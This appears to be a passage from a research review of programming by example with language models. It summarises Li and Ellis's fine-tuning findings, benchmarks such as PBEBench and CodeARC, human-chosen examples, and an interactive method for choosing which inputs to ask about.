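Li and Ellis conclude that "one should be hesitant about claiming that PBE is 'solved'". They point out that researchers build benchmarks to test what is just becoming possible, so a high score may only mean that systems can now do more than when the benchmark was built. Benchmarks can also miss the many rare problems that people bring to a real product. Whatever its score, a neural system is expensive to run, hard to predict and fragile on unfamiliar problems.

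Li and Ellis argue, however, that this fragility has limits. Unfamiliar problems "merely become harder to solve" rather than unsolvable, which is why adaptation can work. They remain optimistic that fine-tuned language models will greatly widen the range of problems PBE can handle.

It is fair to call the unfamiliar text-editing problems merely harder for the model, since it still solved 59% of them before any adaptation. That description is less convincing for the drawing problems it still could not solve after adaptation. Their solutions presumably had some tiny probability under the model, so in principle these problems were also only harder, but the model never solved them with the amount of search Li and Ellis used.

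## Tests of models that are only prompted, and of examples given by people

Someone who wants to reformat a column of dates is more likely to paste some examples into a prompt and ask for a program than to fine-tune a model first. Li and Ellis tested several models this way and called them "poor PBE systems". The fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones in all three domains, though Li and Ellis plotted the scores without printing the numbers.

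For the list and text tasks, one prompt gave only the assertions that the function had to satisfy. Another also asked the model to think step by step, but GPT-4 Turbo still did worse than the fine-tuned models. For the drawing tasks, the fine-tuned models received a grid of digits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received the actual picture. Their prompt also listed the pen commands and included sample drawings with their programs, such as a five-sided snowflake and a set of concentric circles.

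The fine-tuning results make it less clear that language models reason weakly from examples and depend on descriptions in words. Li and Ellis trained DeepSeekCoder 33B on synthetic programs that it had written itself, so it could already produce programs of roughly the right kind. It struggled to infer a program from its inputs and outputs, but improved a great deal after training on 10,000 practice problems. Inexperience explains GPT-4o's difficulty with the drawings equally well, because it knew the custom drawing library only from its prompt.

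### Do examples just say less?

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, compared giving models descriptions with giving them examples, using the same 172 functions. Most came from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The other 24 came from Code Hunt, a game in which players deduce a secret function from test results. Fu and colleagues renamed every function "Puzzle" so that models could not use its name as a clue. They tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

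Their procedure partly allowed for ambiguous examples. Suppose the hidden function checks whether the third number is the sum of the first two, and the examples are 1, 2, 3 (true), 10, 5, 2 (false) and 5, 2, 3 (false). A program that checks whether the numbers are increasing also fits. The test software would detect that this program differs from the hidden function, add examples that show the difference, such as 2, 3, 4 (false), and prompt the model to try again. This could repeat for up to five rounds, but an attempt ended as soon as the model's program contradicted an example the model had been shown.

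GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the functions within ten attempts when given a description and a few examples, but 30% to 32% when given examples alone. The best open model, DeepSeekCoder 6.7B, fell from 88% to between 22% and 24%.

Some of this fall must come from the ambiguity of examples. But the models also often wrote programs that didn't fit the examples in the prompt, and fitting those requires no further information. With three examples, only 31% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts fitted all of them. In one case the hidden function added 17, so the inputs 17, 35 and -21 became 34, 52 and -4. Code Llama's program squared the number, subtracted 10 and took the remainder after dividing by 100, which gives the wrong output for all three inputs.

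Extra examples also helped very little. GPT-4o-mini's final score hardly changed when it got ten examples per round instead of three, and about 90% of its successes came in the first two rounds.

Adding a few words helped much more. Fu and colleagues gave the models a keyword for each function that indicated only its general type. For "return x + 17", the keyword was "Arithmetic Operation". The table gives the share of functions for which at least one of five attempts succeeded:

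| Model and test | Examples only | With a keyword | With a full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, fits the first examples | 49% | 61% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, correct function | 26% | 45% | 88% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B, fits the first examples | 35% | 51% | 88% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B, correct function | 18% | 37% | 83% |

A keyword can help a model find the correct function by ruling out some of the programs that fit the examples. But it cannot change which programs fit, so the rise from 49% to 61% must have another cause. Most likely, the model had trouble coming up with a suitable program, and the keyword guided its search. This supports Li and Ellis's suspicion that models of that period relied on verbal cues.

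The fall is probably exaggerated. HumanEval is widely used, so the models may have seen its descriptions and solutions in training. Ten attempts is also a small search budget, since Li and Ellis's fine-tuned models needed tens or hundreds. Examples are sometimes more useful than a description. In one HumanEval problem, two groups of n cars drive towards each other, and the program must return the number of collisions. The answer is n², which is easier to see from a few pairs of numbers than from the story. Fu and colleagues found that some models could solve problems like this from examples but not from descriptions.

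### Models that reason before they answer

Prompted models have improved a lot since then. In *PBEBench*, Naik, Prakam and colleagues (2025) measured how much working through a problem before answering helps a model. In each problem, the model must find a sequence of text replacements that turns every input into its output. Order matters because each replacement acts on the result of the one before. Replacing "a" with "bc" and then "bc" with "x" turns "a" into "x", while the reverse order turns it into "bc". Historical linguists face a similar problem when they work out which sound changes, in which order, turned the words of an ancestral language into those of its descendants. The PBEBench problems use random strings, so knowing real languages or familiar programs helps little.

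The easier set contains 1,008 problems, each with five examples and a chain of two to five replacements. Models had one attempt at each. Three of them could run either normally or in a mode where they reason at length before answering:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 36.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.7% | 35.8% |

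The Qwen result is the most striking, because the same network went from solving almost no problems to solving two in five. The Claude models gained less, perhaps because they had only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, did best with 72.4%. Prompted models therefore did not necessarily need training on PBE problems to gain what they lacked in 2024. General training in reasoning, and enough tokens to reason with, made a large difference.

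In a second test, Naik and colleagues gave the models the correct replacements in the wrong order and asked them to restore the original order. GPT-5 succeeded 99.7% of the time, so its remaining difficulty on short chains was mostly in finding the replacements.

The main benchmark has 50 examples per problem and chains of up to 20 replacements, and further sets have chains of 25 and 30. GPT-5 solved 94% of the problems of length ten with a single attempt at each. With four attempts, it solved 44% at length 20, 14% at length 25 and 5% at length 30. With 32 attempts per problem, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 84% at length ten and 5% at length 20.

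These results are for models released in August 2025, with small search budgets. General-purpose models have improved greatly since, as their ARC scores show, so the 5% result at length 30 does not show the limit of what current models can do.

This fall with length contrasts with Li and Ellis's finding that program length predicted difficulty poorly. The difference probably arises because a long Python function may consist of familiar patterns that a model can write almost automatically, while each random replacement has to be worked out separately. With 52 letters and up to three characters on each side, there are about 20 billion possible replacements, and therefore about 10²⁰⁶ chains of 20.

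More examples did not make the task easier either. When Naik and colleagues raised the number of examples on short chains from five to 50, the scores of two open models stayed about the same or fell slightly. Each replacement affected 31% of the examples in the small sets but only 14% in the large ones, so the models had more text to process, and a smaller share of it was evidence for each replacement.

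PBEBench also has no held-out examples, so it leaves out part of what Li and Ellis measured. It checks a program only on the examples the model has seen, and a model passes if it finds any chain that fits them, even if that chain would fail on new strings.

### Language models that write the search program

Sampling more programs raises PBEBench scores but takes more compute. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b 32 attempts per problem. The model solved 93.8% of the easier set, up from 62.5% with one attempt, and 68.4% of the problems with two to 20 replacements.

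They then tried using language models to build a conventional PBE system. A coding agent, a language model that can edit and run code, read about 100 records of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on sample problems, including failures. It used these records to write a search program that needs no language model to run. Seven such programs together solved 84.7% of the harder set, and calling gpt-oss-120b on the rest raised this to 85.8%. Building all seven cost about $7, compared with $58 for sampling from gpt-oss-120b on every problem. Zhang and Park (2025) also tried a conventional solver before a language model in *PBE Meets LLM*, a study of table transformations.

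This reverses the roles in Li and Ellis's system, where the language model proposes each program and the surrounding code only checks it. Here the model designs the search once, and a small language of text replacements again makes that search manageable. The records of reasoning seem to have helped, although results also varied a lot between runs. The best search program that the agent wrote with them solved 74.7% of the harder set, compared with 24.8% for one written without them.

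Naik and colleagues ran the search programs on word lists from 3,077 real pairs of ancestral and descendant languages. Most of the programs solved around 70% of these problems when they could use long chains, but only about 30% when the rules had to be compact. Naik and colleagues suspect that the programs tend to patch individual examples, which satisfies the check without capturing a general sound change.

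### Whether people give good examples

All these tests use examples that researchers selected or generated by computer. In practice, the examples come from a user, who may not know which ones a system needs.

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette and colleagues (2026) asked people to teach six programming concepts by giving examples, then passed the examples to five program synthesis systems. The systems could learn perfect programs from an expert's examples, but usually not from ordinary people's. Randomly chosen examples worked better than ordinary people's.

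A person could choose less informative examples than chance would. Someone teaching "subtract the smallest item" might keep writing lists whose smallest item comes second. Ten such examples would still be consistent with "subtract the second item", while a few random lists would probably rule it out. High scores on benchmarks may therefore overstate how well the same systems would work for users. Fu and colleagues also found that the choice of examples matters for language models. Most individual examples made little difference, but for each of about ten, the average success rate was more than 40 percentage points higher when the prompt included it.

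A system could instead choose the inputs and ask the user only for the outputs. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Robin Chan and Ryan Cotterell propose a way to do this:

1. A language model generates many candidate programs from the initial examples.
2. The system runs them on a pool of inputs and groups the programs that always give the same outputs. Each group gets a weight based on how probable the model considers its programs.
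3. If one group has more than half the total weight, the system returns a program from it.
4. Otherwise, the system asks for the output on the input that is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. It discards the programs that give a different answer, generates new ones if too few remain, and returns to step 3.

With the two subtraction rules above, asking about 4, 2, 8 would be useless because both rules give the same answer. Asking about -7, 0, 2 would eliminate one of them. If a question splits the weight evenly between two possible answers, its answer provides one bit of information.

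Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the weight of the correct group at the start, with p no more than one half, and suppose every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits. The number of questions T then satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1.

If the correct group starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024 and every answer provides at least one bit of information, ten questions are enough. This limit applies to the exact calculation, which the practical system only approximates with a finite sample of programs.

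They tested the system on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. A system can request the output for any input it chooses, up to 30 examples in total. The comparison was with CodeARC's own method, in which the language model decides for itself what to ask and when to stop. These are the results with ten initial examples:

| Model | Accuracy, model decides | Accuracy, new method | Examples used, model decides | Examples used, new method |
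|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B. The largest reduction in examples was 10.5, for Qwen2.5-7B when it started from one example instead of ten. Ministral-8B did worse with the new method. All six models in the study were open and had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the accuracies are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

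Choosing the most informative question mainly reduced the number of questions needed. Accuracy was about the same when Chan and Cotterell chose inputs in other ways, including at random, and kept the rest of the method. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from keeping track of many candidate programs and eliminating them as answers arrive.

The main weakness is that the models are overconfident. For every model, the leading group was correct far less often than its weight implied. If the model gives "subtract the smallest item" 90% of the weight, the system returns it without asking anything, even though such groups are right far less than 90% of the time.

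In this experiment too, a computer answered the questions by running the hidden function. A person may make mistakes, lose patience after 20 questions, or be unsure what the output should be for a strange input. Answering questions is probably easier than inventing good examples, but the experiment did not test that.

### How later papers summarise Li and Ellis

Later papers have summarised Li and Ellis's findings in different ways. Chan and Cotterell write that Li and Ellis "report a substantial gap to hand-engineered systems". This is a fair description of the prompted models, which Chan and Cotterell are discussing there. It would be misleading as a summary of the whole paper, because the fine-tuned models beat several hand-engineered systems on lists and drawings.

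In the introduction to *ReaComp*, Naik and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that language models can perform strongly at PBE when they sample many programs or revise their attempts. They don't mention the fine-tuning, without which the results were poor. Li and Ellis also did not have their models revise failed programs, because generating new ones from scratch already beat the earlier systems.

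*ReaComp*, a later paper by the same authors, gives a better summary. It says that off-the-shelf models were weak at PBE but could become competitive after fine-tuning, especially on problems similar to their training data. The 2024 paper supports all of this, although "off-the-shelf" refers to the models of 2024.
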